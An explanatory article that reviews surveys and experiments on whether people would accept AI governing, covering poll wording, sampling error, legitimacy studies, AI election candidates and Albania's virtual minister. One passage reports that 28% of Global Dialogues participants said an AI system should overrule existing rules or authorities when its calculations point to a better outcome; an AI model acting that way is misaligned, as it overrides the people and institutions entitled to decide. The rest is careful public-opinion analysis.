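# Would the public support rule by AI or a world transformed by AI? What surveys show

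## What do these surveys ask, and how should a result be read?

Pollsters now regularly ask the public about advanced AI. Some questions ask whether an AI system should make decisions that elected politicians now make. Others ask whether anyone should build superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A few describe a life that such AI might bring, in which people don't need to work or don't age, and ask whether respondents would want it. Support across these questions ranges from single digits to clear majorities.

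Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025) found that 41% of likely US voters under 40 supported giving an advanced AI system authority over most public policy decisions. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reported that about 8 in 10 US adults want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. That poll came from AP-NORC, a polling centre of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC. leogao's *My hobby* (2026) found that only 6% of a small online sample of Americans thought building superintelligent AI would be a good idea. The pollsters asked about different things, so the 41% does not necessarily conflict with the other two figures.

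### Four objects of opinion

Rule by AI, which Rasmussen asked about, means that an AI system has the authority to make binding public decisions, such as setting the tax rate. Human control over AI, which AP-NORC asked about, means that people can direct, correct and stop AI systems. People use the phrase "AI control" for both, but either can exist without the other. A country could let an AI system write its budget while parliament kept the power to overrule the system or switch it off. Someone who liked that arrangement could belong to both the 41% and the 8 in 10 without contradiction. People could also lose the ability to stop an AI system that had never held public authority.

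The AP-NORC question was also about importance. The 8 in 10 are those who answered "extremely" or "very" important, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), and nearly as many gave the same rating to protecting workers. Respondents could choose that answer without giving anything up. Pew Research Center (2025) found that a majority of Americans want more control over how AI is used in their own lives, but this more personal kind of control has little to do with whether parliaments govern AI or whether people can shut it off.

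Whether to build superintelligent AI is a separate question. A voter might trust a fairly ordinary AI system with zoning decisions and still think it reckless to build one that is smarter than everyone. The last topic is the AI-driven transformation that might follow. This means a change in how people live, brought about by AI, as large as the end of necessary work or of ageing. In leogao's surveys, 66% said they would choose to live forever in perfect health, while 75% called building superintelligent AI a bad idea. The question about living forever did not mention AI, so people could want to live forever without having a view on using AI to make it possible.

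### How a percentage is made

A survey percentage is an estimate about millions of people based on answers from a few hundred or a few thousand, and how the pollster found those people can affect its accuracy. For a probability sample, the pollster draws respondents at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population. The big American online panels of this kind mostly recruit by writing to randomly selected home addresses from the postal service's list. An opt-in sample consists of people who signed up to answer surveys, usually for pay, after seeing an advertisement or a website that offers rewards.

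Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* tested the two methods by comparing six samples of about 5,000 US adults each, from the summer of 2021, with 28 facts known from government data. The probability panels missed the true figure by 2.6 percentage points on average, and the opt-in samples missed it by 5.8. Among adults under 30, the error was 3.6 points for the probability panels and 11.2 for the opt-in samples. That age group makes up a good part of Rasmussen's under-40s, but the published toplines do not include how Rasmussen found its respondents, so it is hard to know how far Pew's finding applies to them.

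Probability panels are also flawed, because the people who agree to join are unusually civic-minded. All three panels in Pew's comparison overestimated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, while two of the opt-in samples got it almost exactly right. A task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research, quoted in *The Accuracy of Measurements*, agreed that opt-in polls have a decent record in elections but found the evidence less clear on other subjects. Pollsters can check their methods against election results every few years, but they have no such check for questions about AI lawmakers.

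After the interviews, pollsters weight the answers to make the sample resemble the population. If people without a degree make up 60% of the population but only 40% of the sample, the pollster counts each of their answers one and a half times and everyone else's for less. AP-NORC adjusts for age, gender, region, race, education and 2024 vote, according to its *July 2026 Methodology* (2026). These adjustments can be large. In Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an opt-in survey of 1,202 adults, the weights ran from 0.13 to 2.36, so one person's answer could count 18 times as much as another's. Weighting corrects only the imbalances that the pollster can measure. People who fill in online surveys for money may be more at ease with computers than neighbours of the same age and schooling, which could matter a good deal on a question about AI. Rutgers'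 *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* addressed part of this problem by also weighting for internet use.

The margin of error covers only the luck of the draw. For a random sample of $n$ people in which a share $p$ gives some answer, the usual 95% margin is

$$\text{margin} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a pollster repeated the survey many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true share. Pollsters normally publish the margin at $p = 0.5$, where it is widest. For 500 people it is $1.96 \times \sqrt{0.25/500} = 0.044$, or 4.4 points. Weighting widens the margin, because a sample in which some answers count more than others contains less information than an unweighted sample of the same size. Statisticians account for this by multiplying the quantity under the square root by a number called the design effect. The Annenberg Public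 Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a probability survey of 1,320 adults, had a design effect of 1.67, which raised its margin from 2.7 points to 3.5.

| Respondents | Simple margin at 50% | Same, with a design effect of 1.67 | Simple margin at 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | ±6.9 points | ±9.0 points | ±3.3 points |
| 500 | ±4.4 points | ±5.7 points | ±2.1 points |
| 1,500 | ±2.5 points | ±3.3 points | ±1.2 points |

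Small samples are therefore less of a problem for very lopsided results. According to leogao's comment thread, the samples had 200 to 500 people, and even with 200, chance alone would be very unlikely to turn a true 20% into 6%. A large sample can still mislead if people aren't selected at random. Rutgers surveyed 5,154 people from an opt-in source. The simple formula gives a margin of error of 1.4 points, but it assumes random selection, and Pew's comparison suggests that the errors from recruitment are several times larger.

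Figures for subgroups are much less precise than those for the whole sample. In AP-NORC (2026), a July poll of 1,165 adults, the margin of error was 3.7 points for the whole sample, 5.4 for Democrats, 6.0 for Republicans and 8.2 for the 256 independents. The margin for a difference between two groups is the square root of the sum of their squared margins, so a gap of less than about 8 points between Democrats and Republicans in that poll could reasonably be due to chance.

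The answer options also affect the result. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five probability surveys about AI in general. Pew offered a middle answer, which 37% chose, and 9% said they were more excited than concerned. Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, and 34% said more good. Negative views led in all five surveys, so that finding is solid, but the share of enthusiasts can be about a tenth or a third, depending on the survey.

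A "not sure" option has a similar effect. Asked about the pace of AI development, 64% of AP-NORC's respondents said too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow, which leaves almost nobody undecided. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 16% were not sure, and the other answers were 63%, 19% and 2%. The people worried about speed seem to have known their minds, and the uncertainty came out of the other two answers. (The surveys were seven months apart and worded differently, so this is suggestive at best.)

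### Was there an opinion to measure?

Some people who answer a survey question had no view until the interviewer asked, so they make up an answer on the spot. Political scientists call such an answer a non-attitude. The idea goes back to Converse's 1964 essay *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, which drew on interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many changed sides from one interview to the next, with no visible trend in either direction. Converse tested a simple model in which one group holds a fixed opinion and everyone else answers at random, with either side equally likely. If that is right, everyone who switched between the first two interviews was answering at random, and their second answers should not predict their third. The data fitted this prediction almost exactly on a question about the government's role in electric power and housing.

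Later researchers explained the same instability more charitably. They argued that most people hold several conflicting considerations and answer based on whichever is foremost in their minds when asked. This seems plausible for AI. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues reviewed surveys from around the world in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (2025) and found that many people hold mixed or even inconsistent views.

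Annenberg's survey allows a rough present-day check on how stable people's answers are, because 1,241 people took it twice, about four months apart. The correlation between a person's two answers was 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the United States and 0.55 for new data centres nearby, where random answers would give 0 and perfect consistency would give 1. The answers therefore reflect real opinion, but with a lot of noise. The 0.64 probably overstates the public's consistency a little, since it is based on only 1,089 of the 1,241, presumably because people who were unsure either time were left out. People are also at least familiar with data centres, whereas they have never seen an AI system that writes the laws, so one would expect their answers about such a system to change more.

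Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser's *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981) gives the classic demonstration. In one group of respondents, about 60% agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime. In another group, about 57% agreed with the opposite statement, that social conditions are more to blame. These views contradict each other, so they cannot both be majority views. This method is called a split-sample experiment. The survey gives randomly chosen groups different wordings, so that a difference in answers can be attributed to the wording. Comparing two separate polls with different questions gives weaker evidence of a wording effect, because the respondents and dates differ too.

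Paid online samples contain a cruder form of yes-saying. In Pew's comparison, 8% of opt-in respondents, and 15% of those under 30, answered "Yes" to at least 10 of 16 unrelated questions, compared with 1% to 2% on the probability panels. Pew concluded that many of these people were making little or no effort to answer truthfully. Such respondents distort estimates of rare opinions the most. If 3% of young adults hold a view and 15% of the sample says yes to everything, the survey will show about 18% support for it ($0.15 + 0.85 \times 0.03$). If half of young adults hold the view, the same 15% will raise the figure only to 57.5%.

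Something like this seems to have happened in Roser's example of why to leave out opt-in polls. One such poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew put the question to its own probability panel, the figure was 3%. Careless yes-saying normally pushes agreement up, so surprisingly high support for a strange AI proposal among young people on an opt-in panel deserves suspicion. A very low figure, such as leogao's 6%, is harder to explain away.

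### Opinion and legitimacy

People quote these percentages partly because they think public support would make a decision about AI more legitimate. Political scientists distinguish three reasons people accept a decision: citizens had a say (input legitimacy), the process was fair and open (throughput legitimacy), and the results are good (output legitimacy).

A survey question can emphasize one of these and leave out the others. Before asking about AI, Rasmussen reminded respondents that many Americans are unhappy with how effective their government is. That reminder appeals to output, and a person who thinks lawmakers do a bad job could say yes to the question without considering how voters would remove an AI system that did worse.

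## How many people say they would let AI govern?

Most of the figures people quote on this question come from three surveys. Only the Rasmussen Reports survey, the source of the 41% figure, asked about rule by AI in the full sense. The 51% from IE University in Spain comes from a question about giving some seats in parliament to an algorithm. The 37% from the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that gathers views on AI from dozens of countries, comes from a question about who would make better decisions.

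### The Heartland poll

Rasmussen polled 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39 for the Heartland Institute, an American free-market think tank, by telephone or online from 31 October to 2 November 2025. It began the question about lawmakers by saying that advances in AI and data collection had led some people to suggest a bigger role for AI in society, and that "many Americans are unhappy with the effectiveness" of officials, agencies and politicians. It then asked whether, "if AI continues to improve", respondents would back a proposal to "take power away from most human lawmakers" and authorise an advanced AI system to "control the majority of public policy decisions".

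In the next question, which followed the same pattern, Rasmussen told respondents that many Americans are dissatisfied with the Constitution and the Supreme Court. It then asked whether they would support revising the Constitution so that an advanced AI system could determine the rights of individuals and families, including those concerning speech, religious practices and property.

| Proposal | Strongly support | Somewhat support | Somewhat oppose | Strongly oppose | Not sure |
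|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI controls most policy decisions | 20% | 21% | 15% | 34% | 10% |
| AI determines individual rights | 15% | 21% | 18% | 38% | 9% |

Opponents outnumbered supporters on both questions, by 49% to 41% and by 56% to 36%. They also felt more strongly. About seven in ten opponents of AI lawmaking were strongly opposed, while only half of its supporters were strongly in favour.

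The pollster's own article, Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power*, puts strong support for AI lawmaking at 21% and strong opposition at 35%. Each figure is a point higher than in the toplines, but the totals are the same. A bigger problem is that the article describes more than a third of young voters as willing to let AI replace the Constitution and the Supreme Court. In the rights question, Rasmussen had asked about revising the Constitution and hadn't proposed abolishing the court.

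The wording probably raised support. Both questions begin by mentioning the public's dissatisfaction, which is a reason to say yes, and neither includes a reason to say no. Telling people that others already suggest a bigger role for AI also makes the proposal sound less strange.

Rasmussen's condition that AI "continues to improve" doesn't specify how much better the AI would have to get, so it's hard to know what a yes means. One respondent may have pictured a slightly better chatbot, and another a system with decades of good decisions behind it. The second could say yes and still vote against giving power to any existing AI.

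But the phrase "take power away" is blunt, and a gentler question about letting an AI system handle legislation might have attracted more support. Only a split-sample experiment could show how many percentage points each phrase adds or subtracts.

Donald Kendal, who directs the Heartland centre behind the poll, said the results showed an "AI strong man mentality" among younger Americans, which he attributed to disillusionment with traditional institutions. He may be right, but the poll can't show whether dissatisfied people were keener on AI, because Rasmussen told respondents that many Americans were dissatisfied without asking how satisfied they were themselves. Heartland presents the result as a warning, which a high number strengthens.

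Support also hardly depended on what the AI would control. It was 41% for policy, 36% for individual rights and 35% for the world's largest militaries. These powers are very different, so the figures would probably vary more if people had weighed each proposal on its merits. Perhaps about a third of these young voters like the general idea and said yes to each version of it, but we can't tell from the totals alone whether the same people said yes every time.

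Heartland does not appear to have repeated the questions in 2026, so it is hard to say whether support has since moved.

### Seats in parliament for an algorithm

IE University's first report on the subject, *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* (2019), drew on a survey in eight European countries. A quarter of respondents said they would prefer AI to make important decisions about running their country, rising to a third in the Netherlands, Germany and the United Kingdom. Yet about 70% of respondents thought new technologies would do more harm than good without proper control, and 70% wanted politicians to curb automation even if that slowed progress.

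In January 2021 IE University put a different question to 2,769 adults in eleven countries. It asked whether they favoured having fewer members in their national parliament and "giving those seats to an artificial intelligence algorithm" that would use their data "to maximise your interests". *European Tech Insights 2021* (2021) reports that across the nine European countries, 51% were in favour and 49% against.

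The last part of that question assumes that the algorithm would work in people's interests, which is what a sceptic would most want to check. It also mentions access to personal data, which must have put some people off.

The national samples were small. Dividing 2,769 people among eleven countries gives about 252 each, and the simple margin of error for a sample of that size is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{252}} = 0.062$$

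or 6.2 points either way. The table applies the same formula to each country's own figure.

| Country | In favour | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| China | 75% | 70–80% |
| Spain | 66% | 60–72% |
| Italy | 59% | 53–65% |
| Estonia | 56% | 50–62% |
| Poland | 55% | 49–61% |
| France | 52% | 46–58% |
| Sweden | 47% | 41–53% |
| Germany | 46% | 40–52% |
| Netherlands | 44% | 38–50% |
| United States | 40% | 34–46% |
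| United Kingdom | 31% | 25–37% |

Within Europe, only Spain and Italy had a clear majority in favour, and only the United Kingdom had a clear majority against. IE University described the Germans, the Dutch and the Swedes as mostly against, but in samples of this size those results could be due to chance, though only just in the Dutch case. The respondents also came from panels that recruit through social media, direct mail and referrals, so the real uncertainty is larger than sampling error alone.

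The European figure of 51% matches a plain average of the nine national figures, in which Estonia counts as much as Germany. The simple margin of error for the nine countries together is about 2 points, so the survey could not establish a European majority even if its sampling had been perfect.

The lack of a "don't know" option probably mattered more than the margin. The university offered one on many of its other questions. Among Europeans, 11% chose it when asked about voting by smartphone, and 41% when asked whether Europe should side with the United States or China. If 11% had also chosen it on the algorithm question, drawn proportionally from supporters and opponents, support would have been 45%, too low for a headline about half of Europe.

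The political scientist Pascal König raised a more basic objection in *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government* (2022). The question combines two proposals, having fewer human members of parliament and giving the empty seats to an AI, and respondents had to accept or reject both. Someone who thinks there are too many politicians might say yes even if they don't particularly want the AI, while someone who wants the AI but also wants to keep all the human members has no good answer. König therefore suggested that some of the support may come from discontent with politics.

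Suppose the 2019 survey was right that a quarter of Europeans wanted AI to make important decisions. If a third of the rest said yes in 2021 only because they wanted fewer politicians, the total would be 50% ($0.25 + 0.75 \times \tfrac{1}{3}$), even if support for AI had not grown. The one-third figure is invented, but many people do want smaller parliaments. In an Italian referendum four months before the 2021 survey, about 70% of voters approved cutting the number of parliamentarians by more than a third, with no proposal to replace them with AI.

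Other answers in the survey fit König's reading. Only about a third of Europeans preferred an AI to a civil servant for decisions about their welfare payments or a work visa. It would be strange if half of them still trusted an algorithm to vote on the national budget. Their support for giving it that vote makes more sense if many were thinking about the politicians who would lose their seats. Respondents also ranked an end to corruption as the most important step towards restoring their belief in democracy.

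Oscar Jonsson, one of the university's researchers on the survey, gave a similar explanation in a CNBC report that NBC Washington carried. He described a decades-long decline in belief in democracy and said the result was not that surprising given how few people know their member of parliament. This explains why people would want fewer parliamentarians, but not why they would want an algorithm.

The question also concerned only the seats that a smaller human parliament would leave empty. An assembly with 400 people and 100 algorithmic votes would fit that description, and the humans could outvote the AI every time. CNBC kept this distinction, reporting that Europeans would like to see "some" members replaced, but IE University announced in its own press release that half of Europeans wanted to replace their national MPs with robots.

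The question and the list of countries both changed between the 2019 and 2021 surveys, so the results do not show that support doubled. Estonia, Poland and Sweden joined, and Ireland and Portugal dropped out. In the United Kingdom, which was in both surveys, support was about a third in 2019 and 31% in 2021.

### Better decisions and the right to make them

The Collective Intelligence Project runs Global Dialogues, online sessions in which about 1,000 people from dozens of countries answer questions and react to one another's views. Zarinah Agnew, its research director, reported that 37% of participants said AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. The project asked the question in three rounds between March and August 2025, and its *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that agreement rose slightly each time. A rise of a point or two in samples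 this small could be chance. In the ninth round, in 2026, 36.6% of 1,103 people in 69 countries agreed, so any rise did not continue.

A much higher figure, 58%, also circulates, but its meaning has shifted between sources. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*, a newsletter article on one of the 2025 rounds, reported that 58% trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, while 28% trusted elected officials to do so. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* gives 58% as the share who trust chatbots *more than* their elected representatives, a different claim that requires comparing each person's two answers. The totals of 58% and 28% show only that between 30% and 58% trusted the chatbot and not the officials.

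By the end of the year, the number's meaning had changed again. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* (2025), a review of its work, reports that 58% agreed AI could make better decisions than local elected representatives. This contradicts the organisation's own figure of 37%, which is safer to use because Agnew's report, the newsletter and the 2026 round all give figures within about a point of it.

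Even the 37% who agree that AI could make better decisions than politicians may not all consent to rule by AI. Someone with a very low opinion of politicians can agree without having a high opinion of AI. A person can also believe that AI *could* decide better while doubting that any real system will.

The larger problem is that believing someone would decide well is different from giving them the right to decide. A family might believe that a retired judge would settle their quarrels more wisely than they do, and still refuse to be bound by her rulings. They may want to make their own decisions or be able to change their minds, or they may worry about what happens if she is wrong.

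In politics there is a further reason for the gap. König, drawing on the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, argued that AI finds the best way to reach goals already set, while much of democratic politics is about deciding what the goals should be. A voter could think an AI system would design a better tax code than parliament and still want a say in whether taxes should reduce inequality or encourage investment. Asking about "better decisions" leaves this out by taking for granted that everyone agrees on what "better" means.

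Support also depends a lot on who builds the system. In the figures Agnew reported, 15.5% of participants distrusted AI chatbots but 36.9% distrusted AI companies. A participant who thinks of a helpful chatbot when answering may feel differently on remembering that a company would have trained the AI writing the laws.

The 2026 round included questions that come closer to measuring consent to AI rule. When asked how they would most like community decisions to be made, 3.7% of participants chose to have an AI decide on their behalf. Even if all of them believed that AI could decide better than representatives, about nine in ten people with that belief chose something else. When asked to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans, 65.8% of participants said it should still never decide the rules that everyone lives under. Many participants agreed that humans should decide because humans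 are the ones affected.

The 3.7% reflects a dislike of handing over decisions to anyone, since only 8.4% wanted a human to decide on their behalf. Most people chose options that kept them involved, such as having an AI explain the issues to them. Elected politicians would not have done well either. Among the 12% willing to hand over the decision, nearly a third picked the AI. That is fairly close to the 37%, and it suggests that a straight choice between an AI system and a politician would have produced a much higher figure than 3.7%.

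In 2025, however, 28% thought an AI system should overrule existing rules or authorities when its calculations point to a better outcome, according to the organisation's review of that year. These people were granting the AI some authority, not just rating its judgement. The wording stipulates that the outcome is better, or at least that the AI calculates it to be, which makes it easier to agree. The participants are also not representative of the world's population. The organisation recruits them through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies, and two-thirds of those in the 2026 round were under 35.

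### Votes for AI candidates

Survey answers don't commit people to anything, so it would help to see how people vote when AI is on the ballot. A few candidates have given voters roughly that choice. König mentions one who ran for mayor in a Tokyo district, and two more ran in 2024, one in the United States and one in Britain.

Victor Miller, 42, ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, promising to govern through VIC, a chatbot he had built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Miller would serve as its "meat avatar" and carry out its decisions. Thier (2024), in *The rise and fall of America’s AI mayoral candidate*, reported that he received 327 of the 11,036 votes in the August primary, or 3.0%. Local politics is unlikely to produce a much purer offer of rule by AI, but the ballot did not mention it. Wyoming law allows only qualified electors to run, and Laramie County announced in *Cheyenne mayoral candidate Victor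 Miller* that no AI candidate was running and that the ballot would carry Miller's own name. Voters who had missed the news coverage may therefore not have known that he planned to govern through AI.

Steve Endacott, a businessman, made a milder offer when he stood for Parliament as "AI Steve" in the English constituency of Brighton Pavilion. In his statement to voters, reproduced in Democracy Club's *AI Steve*, he promised to attend Parliament in person and let constituents' feedback through the AI guide his votes. Taking instructions from voters through a chatbot is closer to direct democracy than to rule by AI. According to the UK Parliament's *Election for the constituency of Brighton Pavilion on 4 July 2024*, he came last of eight candidates with 179 of 52,363 votes (0.3%), behind the satirical Monster Raving Loony Party with 257.

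The gap between the 3.0% and 0.3% election results and the 41% poll result doesn't show that people don't mean what they tell pollsters. Candidates with no party and no political record usually do badly whatever they propose, and many of their sympathisers vote for someone who can win. Voters in each election were also judging a particular man and a particular chatbot. Someone who told Rasmussen that they would accept an AI lawmaker if AI continued to improve could consistently have thought that a 2024 chatbot was not ready to run Cheyenne.

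A referendum on giving an AI system authority over some area of policy would be a better test, because voters would not also be judging a candidate. Still, the two elections rule out the possibility that many voters in these places were so eager for AI government that they would vote for the first version offered, however odd.

### Albania's virtual minister

Albania's government gave an AI system the title of minister without asking voters. The system, Diella, began in January 2025 as a chatbot on the government's website for public services. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a member of his new cabinet and promised that it would make public tenders, in which companies bid for government contracts, "100% incorruptible".

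DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reported that the president's decree approving the cabinet did not list Diella as a minister. The decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister", and the constitution requires every minister to be a natural person. A month after the launch, DW found no evidence that the system had any real role in decisions, and an information technology specialist told DW that it was "just a chatbot".

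When Rama had a video of the avatar played in parliament on 18 September, opposition members shouted, banged on their desks and walked out. But they were also disputing the legitimacy of the May elections that had returned Rama to power, so the protest is poor evidence of what they thought about AI. Artan Fuga, an Albanian communications professor, suspected that the avatar was meant to draw attention away from the government's own legitimacy.

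There is less evidence of reactions outside parliament. A commentary in Social Europe said many Albanians, who increasingly distrust their government, saw the appointment as an empty gesture. This is one writer's impression, and it concerns trust in Rama's government more than trust in AI. If the impression is accurate, people fed up with corrupt politicians may not welcome an AI system as an alternative, because politicians introduce and control the system.

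IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported in August that prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. The suspect contracts did not cover Diella's own development. A month later, ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported on the irony of the scandal for Diella's first anniversary in office.

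The scandal could easily lower Albanians' opinion of Diella, but that would not be evidence of how they feel about rule by AI, because they have not experienced it. The government has said that Diella's decisions will be open to audit, but as of August 2026 it had not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders.

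## Does support fall as AI moves from advising to deciding?

Diella could oversee tenders by advising the officials who award contracts or by awarding the contracts itself. Researchers who study attitudes to AI in government distinguish the first role, assistance, from the second, delegation. Several academic studies have asked the public about both, either by asking the same people about each or by randomly choosing which one people read about. These studies are better evidence of how support differs between the two than a comparison of separate polls.

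### Helping politicians or replacing them

Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025) surveyed people online in Britain and Japan in November 2024 for *Democracy by algorithm*. They asked respondents to rate their support for two uses of AI over the next few years, from 1 ("do not support at all") to 5 ("support completely"). One was AI helping members of parliament to reach better decisions, and the other was "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians".

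The 990 British respondents gave AI assistance in parliament an average rating of 2.12 and delegation to AI 1.40. The 2,117 Japanese respondents gave them 2.48 and 2.21. All four averages are below the midpoint of 3, so neither public was keen on AI in either role. But support fell by 0.72 points in Britain when AI moved from helping to deciding, compared with only 0.27 in Japan.

Almost half of the British respondents chose the lowest answer for assistance, and nearly four in five chose it for delegation. The averages give an idea of what everyone else thought. If 79% gave delegation a 1, the remaining 21% must have averaged

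$$\frac{1.40 - 0.79 \times 1}{0.21} \approx 2.9$$

so even the people who did not reject AI decision-makers outright were mostly lukewarm about them. Pressat's *As the UK government expands its use of AI*, a press release about the study, put British opposition to delegation at 80%. That seems to count only the people who chose 1. Adding those who chose 2 would make it higher.

In Japan the answers on assistance were spread more evenly, though most people still viewed delegation negatively. Pickering and colleagues attribute the milder Japanese reaction to a long-standing acceptance of robots and automation. Survey researchers have also often found that Japanese respondents avoid the extremes of a scale, which could explain part of the difference. This would pull both averages towards the middle and shrink the gap between them.

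The wording probably widened the gap in both countries. The question about assistance includes the promise of "better decisions", while the question about delegation mentions robots and no benefit, so some respondents may have reacted to the promise more than to who decides. The researchers also excluded anyone who answered "don't know" or skipped an item, which removed a quarter of the British sample and almost a fifth of the Japanese one. The averages therefore cover only people who gave an opinion on every item.

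People who liked one use of AI tended to like the other, but the correlation was 0.5, so one answer accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the other ($0.5^2 = 0.25$). Pickering and colleagues argue that a generally positive view of AI raises support for both uses, while delegation also makes people worry about replacing the judgement of elected people.

A correlation says nothing about how high the support is, so it helps to turn it into a prediction. Take a British respondent who supports assistance completely. Using the averages and the spread of the answers (standard deviations of 1.21 for assistance and 0.86 for delegation), the expected score for delegation is

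$$1.40 + 0.5 \times \frac{0.86}{1.21} \times (5 - 2.12) = 2.4$$

which is still on the side of opposition. The same calculation for Japan gives 3.5, on the side of support. This assumes that the correlation was about 0.5 in each country, and a straight-line prediction is crude at the end of a scale. Still, it suggests that most British enthusiasts for AI advice would not want AI to take over, and that in Japan the two views are closer together.

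### Six levels of authority

König asked 1,115 Germans aged 18 to 74 to rate six uses of AI. In rising order of authority, AI could do routine administrative tasks, do complex ones, inform political decisions in places such as ministries, assist members of parliament, make decisions in place of politicians, or stand for election.

Only routine administration scored above the midpoint of the five-point scale. For the last two uses, only about 10% of respondents scored 3 (neutral) or higher. By comparison, 46% of Germans in IE University's survey had favoured giving parliamentary seats to an algorithm. The introduction to König's survey can't explain the low figure, because it was, if anything, favourable to AI. Respondents first read about real cases in which AI could assist or replace professionals, and König asked them to bear in mind that the technology would probably improve.

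Much of the fall in support therefore came before AI was given any political decisions to make. These Germans were already sceptical of AI that only helps members of parliament, which is consistent with the British and Japanese results.

The six answers also formed a strong Mokken scale, which means that someone who accepts one of the less popular roles for AI usually accepts the more popular ones too. It is very common to accept AI processing forms but not replacing politicians, and hardly anyone holds the opposite view.

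The predictors of support also changed as AI gained authority. Optimism about AI in general, outside politics, was the main predictor of support for using AI in administration and to assist politicians. Its effect on support for replacing politicians was less than half as large, and people's views of what democracy should be like began to matter. König measured how strongly each person held each of five such views.

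| Conception of democracy | What it values | Link with support for AI replacing politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Many competing views, and decisions that people can keep challenging | Lower support (the strongest link) |
| Populist | Carrying out the one true will of the people | Lower support |
| Majoritarian-relativist | Giving people whatever they currently want, with all views equally valid | Higher support |
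| Post-democratic | Leaving professional politicians to get on with it | Higher support |
| Technocratic | Letting experts find the best policy | No clear link |

The last row is surprising because scholars had often described government by AI as a kind of technocracy, so one would expect people who want experts in charge to welcome it. König suggests that people who say they want experts mean human ones. People more open to AI rulers seem to care less about how politicians reach decisions, as long as the results suit the public or nobody bothers them with politics.

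People's views on democracy had almost no bearing on their support for AI at the other two levels, assistance and administration. A committed liberal democrat was about as likely as anyone else to accept AI that helps a ministry prepare a decision. This makes sense if people judge assistance as a tool and delegation as a form of government. But König's model explained only 16% of the variation in support for replacing politicians, compared with 41% for administration and 35% for assistance.

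König found very little sign that people who are fed up with politics want AI to take over when he asked about AI without also offering to cut the number of politicians.

### When AI proposes and politicians approve

In many realistic arrangements between advice and full delegation, an AI system works out a proposal and elected politicians or officials approve it. In April 2019, researchers tested such an arrangement with 572 volunteers from a German online panel. Everyone read a short text about how the European Union divides its annual budget and saw the same pie chart of spending. Only the last paragraph of the text differed. It said the decision was made by EU politicians, by an AI system alone, or by politicians who passed an AI system's proposal.

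Respondents then rated the process on five-point scales for each kind of legitimacy. For input legitimacy, they judged, for example, whether people like them could influence the decision. For throughput legitimacy, they rated how fair, satisfactory and appropriate the process was. For output legitimacy, they judged whether the process would achieve the EU's goals and whether they accepted the decision.

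A team that included two of the same researchers later used much the same measures to study the choice of wind turbine sites in Germany. For *With AI through the energy crisis*, Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026) surveyed 1,205 people in the summer of 2022. An AI system proposed the sites in one version and a citizens' council did in the other, and officials had to approve the proposals in both. For each experiment, the table gives the difference in points from the human arrangement.

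| | EU budget: AI alone | EU budget: AI proposes, politicians approve | Wind power: AI proposes, officials approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input legitimacy | −0.49* | −0.26* | −0.23* |
| Throughput legitimacy | −0.35* | −0.07 | −0.01 |
| Output: reaching the goals | −0.22* | −0.08 | +0.01 |
| Output: accepting the decision | −0.35* | +0.03 | −0.06 |

An asterisk marks a difference that is statistically significant at the 5% level. AI alone did worse than politicians on every measure. Everyone saw the same pie chart, but people accepted the budget less readily when they thought AI alone had drawn it up. The researchers had predicted the opposite for output, expecting people to credit AI with better results.

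With human approval, nearly all of the penalty disappeared, except for a loss of input legitimacy, the feeling that citizens had a say. Even the politicians averaged only 1.90 out of 5 on this measure, so the public hardly felt consulted by the EU to begin with, and AI lowered the score further.

The volunteers in the budget experiment were unpaid and unusually well educated, with 59% holding a degree or similar qualification. Random assignment makes the comparisons between groups sound, but a more typical sample might have reacted differently. The wind-power experiment partly eases this concern because it found the same pattern for AI proposals in a sample that matched the German population by age, gender and education.

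A different weakness of this experiment is that it compared the AI version with a citizens' council, which is not a routine part of German planning and gives residents a visible role. The AI version's lower input score could therefore reflect the lack of a council more than the use of AI. Lünich and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the gap might be smaller if the comparison were with ordinary administrative planning. The experiment also had no version in which AI decided alone.

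The AI and human arrangements scored similarly on throughput, or how fair people thought the process was. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about 0.09 points in favour of the AI arrangement to 0.11 in favour of the human one, so the experiment rules out all but a tiny difference.

Half of the respondents in the wind-power experiment also read a warning from Germany's economics minister, Robert Habeck, that energy had become a weapon. Russia had invaded Ukraine that February, and the researchers wanted to know whether a sense of emergency would make people more willing to rely on AI. The warning made no detectable difference. But people who hadn't read it also saw national security as fairly relevant, so the two groups' sense of emergency may not have differed much.

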